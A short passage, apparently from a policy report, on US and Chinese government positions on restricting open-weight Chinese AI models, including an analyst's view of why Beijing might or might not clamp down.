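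Chinese officials objected more to the idea of a ban than to American worries about safety, at least in the state press. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, Zhang (2026) quotes Chinese experts who said restrictions would expose American weakness and not halt China's progress.

Beijing could stop its developers from publishing weights, so Webster concludes that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents using the models will change its mind, because the strongest models need expensive hardware and the government already watches the platforms anyone would need to reach many people. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason for a clampdown, and open models have become much better at such attacks since K3.

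The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it imposed restrictions, American companies could keep using the versions they had downloaded but would have to find their next model elsewhere. A Chinese rule could also stop a Chinese developer from publishing a dangerous model, which none of Washington's own measures can do.
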